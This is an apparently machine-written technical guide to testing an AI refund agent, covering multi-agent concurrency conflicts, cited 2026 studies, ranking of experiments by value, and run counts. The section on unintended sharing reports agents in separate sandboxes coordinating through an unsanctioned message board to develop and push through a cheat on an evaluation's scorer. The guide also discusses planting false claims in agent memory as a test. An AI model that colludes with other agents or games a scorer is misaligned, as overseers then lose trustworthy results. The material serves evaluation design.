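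The tester should count refunds in the provider's records, not in the agent's log. AgentCheck's retries happen between the agent and the tool, so the agent sees only one call. If a company wrapped its refund tool in the same way, the log could show one successful refund while the customer received two. Searching for identical calls would also miss duplicates with different arguments, such as refunds of $54.04 and $54.00 for the same bottle. In Kraishan's experiment, agents called the same tool at least three times in a row after up to 22.2% of faults, but they used identical arguments in fewer than 2% of runs.

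A retry can be unsafe even when the error message is clear. If an agent's refund fails because another agent has just changed the order, the first agent needs to reread the order before deciding whether the customer is still owed anything.

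## Testing several agents that share state

The refund company wants to run 20 copies of its agent on one orders database, but in all 50 short tests the agent worked alone. When agents share data, the combined result can be wrong even if each agent does its own job correctly. Often no error appears, because nobody has built a check to detect the problem.

### How two correct refunds make a wrong record

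Suppose Mei Davis has an order worth $100, and the database stores how much of it the shop can still refund. She emails about a scratched bowl and, while she waits for an answer, opens a chat about a missing lamp. One agent handles the email and another the chat.

| Time | Email agent | Chat agent | Refundable balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | reads $100 | | $100 |
| 10:01 | | reads $100 | $100 |
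| 10:02 | pays $30, writes $70 | | $70 |
| 10:03 | | pays $50, writes $50 | $50 |

The right balance is $20. The chat agent's write erased the email agent's, which is called a lost update. The shop could now pay Mei another $50, for a total of $130 on a $100 order. A grader that looked at either agent alone would pass that agent, because each one paid the right amount and wrote the balance that followed from what it had read.

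The usual standard for such cases is serializability. A run meets it if the result matches what the agents would have produced by running one at a time, in some order. Here both orders end at $20, so a balance of $50 fails. When different orders give different results, any of those results is acceptable. If Mei asks one agent for $60 and the other for $70, whichever agent goes first should pay and the other should refuse.

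A better refund tool would subtract each refund from the current balance instead of writing a new total. This fixes the first example but not the second, where both agents would read $100 and pay, and the balance would fall to −$30.

*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also requires that everything each agent reads match what it would have read in that order. This matters because agents tell customers what they have read. With the better tool, the database in the first example correctly ends at $20, but the chat agent may still tell Mei that she has $50 left.

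### Why slow reasoning matters

Ordinary software has the same problem, but it usually writes to a record very soon after reading it. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that a language model reasons for seconds to minutes, while most tools finish in milliseconds. Other agents can change the record while the model is reasoning.

If others write to a record at random times at an average rate λ, the chance of at least one write during a gap of length *t* is

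1 − e<sup>−λ*t*</sup>

With six writes an hour, a conflict could affect about 18% of an agent's writes if the gap is two minutes, compared with about 0.008% (one in 12,000) of ordinary software's writes if the gap is 50 milliseconds.

In a long session, the gap can be much longer than two minutes if the agent reads an order at the tenth call and changes it at the hundredth. A short test with fast simulated tools would underestimate the gap.

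The formula also assumes that writes are spread randomly over time, which is too optimistic for refunds. Most orders get no writes for months, but a customer waiting for an email is more likely than usual to open a chat, so two requests about one order tend to arrive together. The company should measure how often two contacts about the same order overlap, which the average number of writes per order does not show.

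### How often agents work from old data

*Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (Khan, 2026), a single-author preprint from June, counts cases in which a shared value changed after an agent read it. Khan ran six scenarios based on public example templates, 100 times each, using GPT-4o and AutoGen, a framework for running several agents together. In five scenarios the agents shared no data they could change, and none of the 500 sessions contained such a case. In the sixth, a planner, an executor and a monitor shared a workspace, and 90 of the 100 sessions contained at least one case.

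That makes 90 of 600 sessions, or 15%, but the overall rate depends on the choice of scenarios. If three of the six had used a shared workspace, it would have been about 45%. The 90% rate is more relevant to a company whose agents share a database. In another of Khan's workloads, an editor and a reviewer both had to read a document before either wrote to it, which guaranteed a rate of 100%.

Khan acknowledges that the contrast between the scenarios follows partly from the definition, since shared data can't change if there isn't any. Khan also found no cases of the problem in 600 recorded runs from MAST-Data, a public collection of multi-agent runs, but most of those runs could not have shown it because no agent read shared data that another agent then changed.

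Many of the changes Khan counted may also be harmless. In one of the 90 sessions, the executor read a task that began "Plan and execute", and the planner later reworded it to "Continue executing". To find out when old data matters, Khan gave agents from the recorded sessions the same prompt twice, once with the old value and once with the new one:

| Agent's job | Decisions that changed |
|---|---|
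| Review a document | 43 of 43 |
| Resolve a support ticket | 18 of 33 |
| Write a definition | 0 of 100 |

The reviewer needed the document to do its job, but the editor wrote the same kind of definition regardless. In all of these cases, the old value was a field nobody had filled in yet. In a separate test where one real value replaced another, 150 of 200 decisions changed. A refund agent resembles the reviewer more than the editor, because the right payment depends on the record's contents.

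Lost updates also occur in existing software. Khan attached four agents to one shared memory block in Letta and asked each to add its next step to a plan. Over six rounds, 18 of the 24 additions disappeared, the number expected if only one agent's text survived each round. Letta's documentation warns about this and advises giving each agent its own section. In deer-flow, an application from ByteDance, a to-do list visible during a run vanished at the end because a later step overwrote it with an empty value.

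Even a single agent can create conflicts if it makes several tool calls at once. Khan asked models to set up a database, fill it and then open it to live traffic, using a standard LangGraph component that starts all the calls from one turn together. GPT-4o-mini issued several calls at once in all 30 turns, and in 22 of them the actions finished in the wrong order. Sometimes live traffic reached a database that didn't exist yet. Claude Haiku 4.5 avoided the problem by issuing one call at a time. The tools and their delays were simulated, so the rates don't carry over to deployment. The conversation log listed the results in the right order every time, so testers would have to check the state of the outside system to find the fault.

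### Ten pairs of conflicting tasks

Lyu and colleagues tested whether coordination can prevent such failures. They took five office tasks and five server-maintenance tasks from existing benchmarks and wrote a conflicting task for each. Two agents, both using DeepSeek-V4-Flash, worked on each pair at the same time. The researchers wrote rules describing the acceptable final states, and a run passed only if its result matched what the two tasks would produce if done one after the other, in either order.

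In one pair, a faulty update has put the wrong software version on three services, and the first agent has to find and repair them all. The second agent has to prepare a trial copy of one of these services, and the copy will later receive a small share of real traffic. In the measured run, the first agent lists the services before the copy exists. The second agent reads the faulty version and builds the copy from it. The first agent then repairs the three services on its list, and both agents report success.

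If the agents had worked one after the other, the copy would have ended up with the right version in either order. If the repair had come first, the second agent would have copied a repaired service, and if the copy had come first, the first agent would have found four faulty services instead of three. In the actual run, the copy kept the faulty version, which causes no alarm until the copy receives traffic. The first agent saw the new copy in its closing check but decided that it wasn't part of the incident, so telling agents to check their work at the end may not be enough.

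Without coordination, only 13% of runs passed. Because Lyu and colleagues built every pair to conflict, this isn't an estimate of how often agents fail in ordinary use, but it makes the pairs good for comparing remedies:

| Method | Time for the service pair | Result | Average speed over ten pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent at a time | 50.2 s | right | 1× |
| No coordination | 31.8 s | wrong | about 1.5× |
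| Locks | 53.1 s | right | 1.04× |
| Check for conflicts, restart if necessary | 63.7 s | right | 0.93× |
| CoAgent | 32.8 s | right | 1.4× |

A lock stops other agents from changing a record while one agent is using it. Agents read widely before they started work, so their locks soon blocked each other. This happened 0.81 times per run on average, and each time one agent had to undo its work and start again. With conflict checks, agents worked without locks but had to restart if something they had read had changed. These runs were slower than runs where agents worked one at a time, and used 1.83 times as many tokens.

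CoAgent instead tells an agent what has changed and lets it decide what to redo. In the service pair, the second agent corrected the version in its copy and kept the rest of its work. The method uses only 1.15 times as many tokens as running one agent at a time, but it depends on the agent's judgment. In five of the 100 runs, the agent wrongly decided that the change didn't affect it.

CoAgent also relies on undoing actions that happened in the wrong order. A payment can't be undone, so CoAgent holds each one back until every agent earlier in the order has finished. A company whose agents mostly make payments would lose much of the gain in speed.

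### Conflicts and wrong results

A tester can count conflicts or wrong final results, and a system with more conflicts can still produce fewer wrong results. *S-Bus* (Khan, 2026), another single-author preprint, distinguishes the two. A structural conflict occurs when two agents read the same version of a record and both write based on it, the second without rereading the record after the first write. A program can find this in the log without understanding the content, but whether the final result is wrong depends on what the agents wrote.

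S-Bus is a server program that sits between agents and their shared records. It tracks which version of each record an agent has read and rejects a write if another record the agent relied on has since changed. Khan tested it with groups of four GPT-4o-mini agents that planned data systems. With the check off, 590 of 639 accepted writes (92%) relied on an outdated record, compared with none of 638 with it on. Agents had to retry often when the check was on, with about 15 rejections in a trial of 16 accepted writes.

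Khan didn't measure whether those 590 writes made the plans worse. Two other experiments suggest that this depends on how the agents divide the work. When each agent wrote to its own record and could read the others, all 600 results were coherent, with or without the check. When all four agents wrote to the same record, the final record contradicted itself more often with the check (90 of 90 trials) than without it (77 of 90).

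This happened because overwriting had been removing some of the contradictions. Without the check, only one agent's change survived each step. When the check rejected an agent's change, the agent tried again, so more incompatible changes ended up in the record, such as a target of 65% in shares followed by one of 60%. A language model judged these results, and Khan hadn't compared its judgments with people's. Still, a company that counted only conflicts would have missed these contradictions and reported a complete success.

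In the editor and reviewer workload from Khan's anomaly study, locks and conflict checks each eliminated outdated reads, but did so by discarding the reviewer's contribution in every session. Testers should therefore count conflicts, wrong results and lost work separately.

### Remedies as test conditions

The refund company can run the same conflicting requests under each remedy it is considering. It should also run them without coordination to confirm that they conflict.

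| Condition | Main cost | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One agent at a time | waiting | an agent relies on something it read before its turn |
| Divided data | someone must know in advance what each request will change | an agent reads a record that another agent is changing |
| Separate copies, merged later | merging, and it can't cover live payments | changes merge cleanly but contradict each other |
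| Conflict detection | repeated work | the check misses something that the agent relied on |

If each request takes five minutes, running one agent at a time limits the company to 12 requests an hour, compared with 240 for 20 agents. But the company only needs to limit each order to one agent at a time. A second request about Mei's order would wait until the first is finished, while requests about other orders continue. This simple remedy would have prevented the lost update in her record.

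Dividing the data works similarly, with each agent responsible for its own set of orders. It fails when a decision depends on something outside the set, such as the number of replacement lamps in stock. The agents in the service pair also wrote to separate records, one repairing existing services and the other creating a new one, but the second agent's work depended on a record the first was about to change.

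Separate copies suit software projects, where each agent can edit its own copy of the code. Yang and colleagues cite results for CAID, a multi-agent coding system that scored 63.3% with separate copies and 55.5% without them. A single agent scored 57.2%, slightly better than multiple agents without separate copies. However, merging tools mainly detect edits to the same lines. If one agent renames a function and another writes new code that uses the old name, the copies can merge without a warning and produce a program that doesn't run.

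Lyu and colleagues found conflict detection slower than having agents work one at a time, while in the main comparison of Khan's anomaly study it used at most about 8% more tokens. This apparent disagreement probably comes from the number of conflicts and how much work each one wastes. Lyu and colleagues used only conflicting tasks and restarted the whole task after a conflict. In a separate experiment with more competition, Khan found that each rejected attempt required about one extra model response. The refund company can limit this extra work by checking for conflicts just before each payment and repeating only the refund decision.

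Agents need more retries when more of them try to change the same record. In the S-Bus tests, an agent needed a limit of 8 retries for a 95% chance of getting its change accepted when four agents competed, and 28 when 32 did. A test with two agents would not reveal that a limit of five retries is too low for larger groups.

The check also needs testing, because it can only use the reads reported to it. In one experiment, Khan had an agent work from an old copy of a record but submit its change with the current version number, and the check accepted the change. A harness that fetches the latest version number just before every write would cause the same problem, because the agent would still have based its decision on the old copy. A check on writes also can't help when an agent only reads a balance and tells a customer what it is.

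### A test with forced timing

It's better for the company to begin with two agents and control their timing than to start 20 at once and wait for something to go wrong. A dangerous overlap may be rare, and a tester can't easily repeat one that happened by chance.

1. Choose two requests that use the same record, such as Mei's refunds of $60 and $70 from a balance of $100. Check that the agent handles each of them correctly alone.
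2. Run the requests one after the other, in both orders, several times. This shows which final states are acceptable. Agents vary from run to run, so the tester should write down a rule, such as "one refund paid and the other refused", instead of requiring an exact copy of the database. If the agents fail even when they take turns, the cause isn't concurrency.
3. Force the overlap. The tester can make the tool server hold the first agent's payment until the second agent has read the balance. The delay has to stay below the tool's time limit, or the test will measure how the agent handles a timeout.
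4. Confirm in the server's log that the calls happened in the intended order.
5. Compare the database, the payment provider's records and the messages to the customer with the result of every possible order. Agents' own reports of success aren't enough, as the service pair showed.

If two agents each make one read and one write, the four calls can be ordered in six ways, and the tester can run them all. In two of these orders, one agent finishes before the other starts. In the other four, both agents read before either writes. With ten calls each, there are 184,756 possible orders, so the tester should concentrate on the calls that touch shared records. The most useful cases are a change made between another agent's read and write, and a new record that appears after another agent has listed the records.

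After that, the company should run all 20 agents with requests arriving at random, including some pairs of requests that concern the same order and arrive close together. Random load can reveal conflicts nobody thought of, such as two agents promising the last lamp in stock to different customers. The logs should record how much time passes between an agent reading a record and changing it, so the company can compare these gaps with those in deployment.

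Twenty agents can run in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ different sequences, which is too many to check. But most of the agents will be working on unrelated customer orders, so the tester can split the run into groups that share no records, even indirectly, and check each group separately. If a group is still too large, simple rules can catch many of the errors. For example, the refunds on an order should never add up to more than the customer paid, and the stored balance should equal the payment minus those refunds. A run that breaks one of these rules contains an error, though a run that meets them all may still not be serializable. The tester can then run the same requests one at a time to see whether running them concurrently caused the error.

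### Sharing that nobody intended

Agents can also share information when testers believe they are isolated. OpenAI's agents coordinated their attack on Hugging Face through an unsanctioned message board, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes took part between July 7 and 13, 2026, according to a summary of the same title by Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators. Within four hours, the agents developed a cheat that worked throughout the ExploitGym evaluation. They then worked together for days to get the scorer to accept their cheats.

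Shared state changes what the evaluation's results mean. Suppose that 600 of 1,200 agents use the same cheat. If the runs were isolated, this would suggest that an agent has about an even chance of finding the cheat by itself. If one agent found it and told the others, the test contains one discovery and 599 copies. The count of 600 is still correct, but the 1,200 runs provide far less evidence than independent runs would about what a single agent would do alone.

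Runs can influence each other even if the agents never exchange messages. If the refund company runs 20 tests at once through one payment test account, an agent may find another run's refund in the account's history and conclude that it has already paid the customer. A shared temporary folder can contain another agent's solution, and a shared memory can pass a poisoned entry from one run to another. Runs that share a limit on calls to an outside service can slow each other down and make an agent look less reliable than it is.

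Before the test, the tester should try to pass a message from one sandbox to another, including through any outside service that both can reach. Each run's data should contain a unique marker, such as an invented customer name, that the tester can search for in the logs of all the other runs. This search will miss information that an agent has reworded, so it also helps to run some tasks one at a time, with a full reset between them, and compare the results with those from the simultaneous runs. If success or cheating is much more common in the simultaneous runs, the tester should look for a shared channel before treating the runs as independent.

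## Deciding which experiments to run first

Testing every condition properly would take the refund company thousands of runs, and it may have time for only two or three experiments before launch. It should start with the experiments most likely to save it from an expensive mistake. Tests of the most likely or worst failures may not be among them, because sometimes the company already knows enough to act without a test.

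### What a test is worth

"The value of an experiment is the decision it changes," according to *CrashGym* (2026), which studies how agents use experiments in simulated market crashes. The refund company has to decide, for each condition, whether to pay for a safeguard. The value of testing first depends on four quantities:

- *p* is the chance that the condition causes serious failures in this agent.
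- *L* is the loss if it does and the company has deployed the agent unprotected.
- *M* is the cost of a safeguard that removes the loss.
- *C* is the cost of the test, including any delay to the launch.

Assume for now that the test always gives the right answer. Without a test, the company can deploy unprotected, with an expected loss of *pL*, or pay *M* for the safeguard. It will choose whichever is cheaper. With a test, it pays for the safeguard only if there is a problem, at an expected cost of *pM*. The test is therefore worth

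min(*pL*, *M*) − *pM* − *C*

This holds when *M* is below *L*. If the safeguard costs more than the loss, the company would never buy it, whatever the test showed, so spending *C* on the test would be a waste.

With *L* at 100 and *M* at 20, the value changes with *p* as follows:

| *p* | Best choice without a test | Expected cost without a test | Expected cost with a test, before *C* | Value before *C* |
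|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | deploy unprotected | 2 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| 0.2 | either | 20 | 4 | 16 |
| 0.3 | buy the safeguard | 20 | 6 | 14 |
| 0.9 | buy the safeguard | 20 | 18 | 2 |

If *p* is 0.02, the company would deploy unprotected without a test and would nearly always be right. If *p* is 0.9, it would buy the safeguard without a test, and the result would rarely change that decision. The test is most valuable when *p* equals *M*/*L*, here 0.2, because the two choices then have the same expected cost and the company has no reason to prefer either.

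Doctors face the same choice when they aren't sure a patient has a disease. The therapeutic threshold is the probability of disease at which treating and not treating are equally good. With *M* and *L* as defined above, it is *M*/*L*. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reviewed estimates for tuberculosis, which differ widely. Calculations from the harms of the disease and of the treatment put the threshold at around 2% to 3% for one form of the disease, but most physicians said they wouldn't treat below 20% to 50%. This may be because physicians give more weight to a death caused by unnecessary treatment than to one caused by leaving the disease untreated.

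An engineer's feeling about whether a safeguard is worthwhile could be just as far from the calculated answer, so it helps to write down *p*, *L* and *M*. If the calculated answer still seems wrong, the feeling may be mistaken, or the numbers may leave out something important, such as the company's reputation.

### When the test can be wrong

Real tests can miss a problem or raise a false alarm. A memory test might miss one because it has too few runs, or because the planted claim never reaches memory. A broken grader can cause false alarms. Let *s* be the chance that the test catches a real problem and *f* the chance of a false alarm when there is none. If the company follows the result, its expected cost is

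*p*[*sM* + (1 − *s*)*L*] + (1 − *p*)*fM* + *C*

With *s* = 0.8, *f* = 0.1 and *p* = 0.3, the test in the example is worth 7.8 before subtracting *C*, instead of 14. Most of the drop comes from missed problems, since each one incurs the full loss of 100.

At *p* = 0.02 and *p* = 0.9, this test is worth nothing at all. After an alarm at 0.02, the chance of a real problem is still only 14%, below the 20% at which the safeguard pays for itself. After a clean result at 0.9, it is still 67%. The company would ignore the result in either case. The formulas that de Rooij and colleagues give for the limits of the useful range become, in this notation,

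lower limit = *fM* / [*fM* + *s*(*L* − *M*)]

upper limit = (1 − *f*)*M* / [(1 − *f*)*M* + (1 − *s*)(*L* − *M*)]

Here the limits are 3% and 53%. Even within them, the test is only worth running if its value exceeds *C*.

*Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (2026) applies the same reasoning to companies deciding which AI projects to try out. It uses the value of perfect information only as an upper bound and bases a pilot's value on what that specific experiment could reveal. For example, a trial in which nobody uses the system's output can reveal errors but not how much money the system would make. The paper recommends against a pilot that costs more than its information is worth, unless there is another reason to run it.

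But a test doesn't have to reproduce deployment exactly. In an analysis in *CrashGym*, the better of two interventions in a simplified simulation was also the better one in the target simulation in nearly all of 48 cases. Likewise, the refund company doesn't need to know whether memory would cause wrong refunds in 4% or 6% of sessions if it would buy the safeguard either way.

### The refund agent's five conditions

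The company is considering these failures and safeguards:

| Condition | Serious failure | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent memory | false claims about the policy lead to wrong refunds | an employee reviews every new memory entry |
| Payload faults | lost replies and wrong data lead to double or wrong refunds | a rebuilt refund tool with idempotency keys and a second source for each order |
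| Live servers | outages and changed servers leave customers without answers | an engineer on call and a backup supplier |
| 20 agents on one database | agents overwrite each other's changes and pay too much | only one agent at a time may work on an order |
| Long sessions | after a compaction, the agent forgets the $200 limit | the refund tool refuses larger payments without approval |

The next table ranks the tests by value. All the inputs are invented, and the amounts are in thousands of dollars.

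| Condition | *p* | *L* | *M* | *C* | Best choice without a test | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent memory | 0.4 | 100 | 30 | 6 | buy the safeguard | 12 |
| Payload faults | 0.3 | 50 | 12 | 2 | buy the safeguard | 6.4 |
| Live servers | 0.3 | 20 | 8 | 2 | deploy unprotected | 1.6 |
| 20 agents on one database | 0.8 | 80 | 10 | 3 | buy the safeguard | −1 |
| Long sessions | 0.5 | 60 | 2 | 5 | buy the safeguard | −4 |

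The company should test memory first, then payload faults, then live servers. For the conditions in the last two rows, the negative values mean that it should install the safeguards now, because each safeguard costs little compared with the loss it probably prevents.

For shared data, this agrees with *Multi-Agent Systems Should Prioritize Concurrency Control* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which recommends that developers build in protection against conflicts from the start. The paper limits this claim to agents that read or change shared data during long periods of reasoning. Agents with separate inputs face less risk, and their main problem may be poor planning or communication. A company whose 20 agents never touch the same record could therefore use a much lower *p*.

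The company still has to check that a new safeguard works, but this is a smaller experiment. It can test the refund tool's $200 limit without an agent by sending the tool an unapproved request for $340.

The ranking doesn't require precise guesses. With the other inputs fixed, the memory test is worth running for any *p* from about 9% to 80%, and it ranks first from about 18% to 59%. The company can therefore run it first without settling whether *p* is 30% or 50%.

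A fixed budget can change the order. If the company has only $4,000 for testing, it can't afford the memory test and should run the other two worthwhile tests. Ranking tests by value per dollar also puts payload faults first (4.2 before *C*, compared with 3 for memory).

The rows also depend on each other when one safeguard covers several conditions. Suppose having an employee approve every refund would cost $35,000 and remove the losses in every row except live servers. The four separate safeguards would cost $54,000, so without any tests the company would choose employee approval. Testing memory and payload faults would then save only about $4,000 after costs, instead of $18,400. The company should therefore look for shared safeguards before planning experiments.

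It should also write down in advance what it will do after each result. If nobody can name a result that would change the plan, the test has no value for that decision. Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, plan this way for a proposed study of whether agents keep their ranks on new tasks. They will weaken their main claim if the rank correlation in the pilot exceeds 0.95, run the full study if it is between 0.65 and 0.95, and run a smaller study if it is below 0.65. The refund company's rule could be to launch with unreviewed memory if 100 runs contain no wrong refund caused by a planted claim, and otherwise to have an employee review the entries.

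### How the order depends on the deployment

The company would need a different order if it deployed a different agent. If the agent had no persistent memory, for example, deployment would match the short test on memory, so the memory row would no longer apply and payload faults would come first.

Suppose instead that the agent keeps its memory but can't issue refunds. It only answers questions and passes refund requests to employees, who check them independently. False memories can still make it misinform customers, but the loss falls to, say, $25,000. The safeguard costs $30,000, so the company wouldn't buy it whatever the test result. The loss from payload faults falls to $5,000, the loss from shared data to $4,000, and the loss from a forgotten refund limit to zero. Outages cost as much as before, because customers still don't get their answers.

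| Test | Value as planned | No persistent memory | No refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent memory | 12 | not needed | −6 |
| Payload faults | 6.4 | 6.4 | −2 |
| Live servers | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 20 agents on one database | −1 | −1 | −3 |
| Long sessions | −4 | −4 | −5 |

Without refunds, only the live-server test is worth running. The negative values in the last column also change meaning, because the best choice in those rows is now to deploy without the safeguard.

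### How many runs to make

If a failure occurs in a share ε of independent runs, the chance that *n* runs contain none is (1 − ε)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to 5% gives the number of runs that have a 95% chance of showing the failure at least once:

*n* = log(0.05) / log(1 − ε)

| Failure rate | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The same formula gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after a test with no failures. After 50 runs without a failure, for example, the bound is 6%. According to *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026), which uses the formula as a stopping rule, such a result can support the claim that a rate is below some value ε, but not that it is zero.

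The usual formula for the standard error of a pass rate *r* is √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n*), which gives zero for 50 passes out of 50 and wrongly implies that the company can be certain of the true pass rate. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against calculating intervals this way, using the central limit theorem, for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points.

When medical researchers see no side effects in more than 30 patients, they use 3/*n* as a shortcut for the upper bound on the side-effect rate. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends this shortcut but also tells reviewers to check how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm. For the refund agent, even 3,000 clean sessions can't rule out double refunds if nobody checks the payment provider's records.

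Finding a failure that occurs in 1 in 1,000 sessions would take about 600,000 tool calls if each session has 200 calls. The company can often avoid most of these calls by deliberately creating the condition that triggers the failure. For example, if the payment server loses a reply in 1% of sessions and the agent then pays twice in 10% of those sessions, the overall rate is 1 in 1,000. If the tester blocks the reply in every run, 29 runs give a 95% chance of seeing a double payment. The company still needs to get the 1% figure from server logs to estimate how much the failure would cost. For rare failures that nobody knows how to trigger, deploying to a few customers first may be better than more testing.

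The right number of runs also depends on the decision. Suppose that memory either causes no wrong refunds or causes one in every 30 test runs. With *p*, *L* and *M* from the ranked table, longer tests are worth:

| Runs | Chance of catching the problem | Value before *C*, in thousands of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 64% | 7.9 |
| 100 | 97% | 17.1 |
| 300 | over 99.9% | 18.0 |

The first 100 runs are worth about $17,000, and the next 200 are worth less than $1,000. After 30 runs without a failure, the chance of a problem falls from 40% to 19%, already below the 30% at which the safeguard pays for itself. A larger test would be more useful if the failure rate could also lie between the two values assumed here.

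All these figures assume that the failure never happens without the condition. If the agent pays a wrong refund in 5% of runs anyway, the company has to compare versions with and without the condition, and the test gets much longer. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 8.3%, the company would need nearly 900 runs of each version.

### Sessions that share a memory or a database

Suppose the company builds 15 memories, tries to plant a false claim in each, and runs 20 customer sessions on copies of each one. The 300 sessions contain much less information than 300 independent ones would, because if the claim didn't get into a memory, it can't cause any of that memory's 20 sessions to fail.

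The standard correction divides the number of sessions by the design effect,

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

where *m* is the number of sessions per memory and ρ measures how alike they are, from 0 (no more alike than sessions with different memories) to 1 (all the same). *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies this to prompts written from shared templates. With 25 prompts per template and ρ at only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so a test has less than a third of its apparent size. With the company's 20 sessions per memory and a ρ of 0.3, it is 6.7. The 300 sessions then count as about 45, and the upper bound after a clean test rises from 1% to about 6.4%. This bound is a rough approximation, but the direction is certain.

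Clustering also makes it easier to miss a problem completely. Suppose 5% of memories contain a fault that makes every session using them fail. The chance that none of the 15 memories has the fault is 46% (0.95¹⁵), and the company would then see 300 clean sessions.

The company can't estimate ρ reliably from a small test. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) notes that pilot studies are usually too small for this, and that the usual corrected standard errors are too low when there are few clusters. If all 300 sessions use one memory, no statistical method can show how much results vary between memories.

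Testing more memories with fewer sessions each would give more information per session, but memories are expensive to build. If building one costs as much as 30 test sessions and ρ is 0.3, about eight sessions per memory gives the most information for a given budget.

If 20 agents run at once on a shared database and its stock count is wrong, all 20 may promise a lamp that isn't in stock. For faults in the shared data, that batch is closer to one run than to 20, so the company needs several batches, each starting from a separately prepared database.

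### Finding failures that need two conditions

Testing one condition at a time can miss failures that need a combination of conditions. For example, an agent might fail in 8% of runs normally, 10% with memory, 10% when other agents are working, and 30% with both. Adding the two separate effects to the baseline would predict 12%, so the other 18 percentage points come from an interaction between them. This could happen if the agents share one memory and a false claim made to one of them reaches the others' customers.

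With five conditions that can each be on or off, there are 2⁵ = 32 combinations. The company can test all of them, or a carefully chosen half. One way to choose is to take the combinations with an odd number of conditions on:

| Conditions on | Number of combinations |
|---|---|
| one | 5 |
| three | 10 |
| all five | 1 |

These 16 combinations are just enough to estimate the average failure rate, the five separate effects and the ten pairwise interactions. Each condition is on in eight combinations and off in the other eight, so its effect is the difference between the two average failure rates. To estimate an interaction, the tester compares the first condition's effect when the second is on with its effect when the second is off. The other half, with none, two or four conditions on, would work equally well for these estimates, but the odd half includes the full deployment. The company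 already has some results with everything off from its 50 short tests.

Running only 16 of the 32 combinations makes some effects impossible to tell apart. The effect of each condition alone is mixed with the interaction of the other four, and the interaction of each pair is mixed with the interaction of the other three. This does little harm if interactions among three or more conditions are small. But a failure that requires memory, several agents and a long session together would also show up, falsely, as an interaction between live servers and payload faults. If the company finds an interaction between two conditions that it can't explain, it should run the other 16 combinations.

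Ten runs of each combination make 160 runs, or about 17,000 tool calls if half of the runs have 200 calls and half have ten. If about 80% of runs succeed, the standard error is 6 percentage points for a separate effect and 13 for an interaction. Spreading 160 runs over a baseline and five single-condition tests would give a standard error of about 11 points and no information about interactions. The combined design is more precise, but it can only detect interactions of roughly 25 points or more. It could easily miss a precondition that rarely leads to failure.

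Interactions are hard to estimate even in much larger experiments. In the 1,350-run fault-injection experiment by Iannillo and colleagues, faults lowered one harness's score by 0.93 points more than another's on a ten-point scale, but the 95% interval ran from 0.01 to 1.86. They treated this as suggestive and warned that they had too few runs to study rare interactions.

The company could also start with all five conditions on. Sixty independent runs without a failure would put an upper bound of about 5% on the failure rate for that combination, and the company might then not need to test the conditions separately. If the agent fails, the tester can turn conditions off one by one to find the cause. However, one condition can keep another from taking effect. For example, an outage that ends a session after 20 calls prevents a compaction that would have removed the refund limit.

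### Other ways to choose the order

Many teams would start with the cheapest test. In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) recommend a version of this for tests of whether a model is dangerous. In their example, an evaluator testing whether a model can find and exploit unknown weaknesses in software could start with HonestCyberEval, which points the model to the part of the code that contains the weakness. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to succeed in real conditions. If the model succeeds, the evaluator moves on to BountyBench, which is closer to an expert's real work, or CyberGym, which covers more weaknesses and appears to be the most expensive of the three.

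This works because one result of the quick test is nearly conclusive. To test reliability, the refund company needs the opposite kind of screen, one harder than deployment, so that a pass is reassuring. It can build one by placing a false claim directly among the agent's retrieved memories, without running weeks of simulated sessions. If the agent rejects many different claims placed this way, the full memory test becomes less urgent.

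Cost alone is a poor guide to which experiments to run first, because it would put the memory test last in the ranked table, although that test is the most valuable.

Starting with the worst harm puts memory first, followed by shared data and long sessions, even though the company should simply install the safeguards for those two. The approach makes more sense when the harm is extreme and the safeguard is expensive. If *L* is 10,000 instead of 100 and *M* is still 20, a perfect test at *p* = 0.02 is worth 19.6 before subtracting *C*, up from 1.6, because without the test the company would have to buy a safeguard that it almost certainly doesn't need. Mougan and colleagues also argue that the precautionary principle in EU law gives considerable weight to continuing the evaluation until evaluators are confident enough in their estimate of the risk. Expected loss in dollars is also a poor measure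 of irreversible harm.

A third option is to start with the condition that occurs most often. This gives a good estimate of ordinary performance, and *L* already includes how often the condition arises. But it is hard to find out which conditions are common. The mixture of faults that Iannillo and colleagues based on bug reports was 71% explicit errors and 19% quiet faults in the content of a response. They acknowledge that bug reports overrepresent persistent, reproducible faults. Quiet faults are probably underreported too, because people are less likely to notice them. Agents also may not encounter faults in the intended proportions. Temporary and intermittent faults made up nearly 9% of the mixture but only nine of the 1,905 faults that fired, partly because MCP-Injector triggered intermittent faults far less often than the bug reports implied.

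Finally, there is a good argument for repairing the company's existing benchmark first, since a bad grader can spoil every later experiment. Patel and colleagues cite a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks on which a language-model judge agreed with human experts less well than the experts agreed with each other (0.61 against 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement). They also found that several teams' measurements of agent speed included long delays from starting and connecting to MCP servers, so a faster model could appear to make little difference.

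Removing the errors from the imperfect test in the example would raise its value from 7.8 to 14, so a repair that does this is worth 6.2 for each similar test that uses the repaired part. The company should therefore first fix the parts that its new experiments will share, such as the refund grader, the logs and the database reset. It can put off rewriting an ambiguous task that none of them will use.

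## Checking test results against deployment

The refund company can use its experiments to forecast how the agent will do after launch, but the forecast could be wrong. To find out, the company has to write it down in a form that later results could contradict. "The agent should do well with most customers" is too vague, because almost any result would be consistent with it.

### Writing a forecast that can fail

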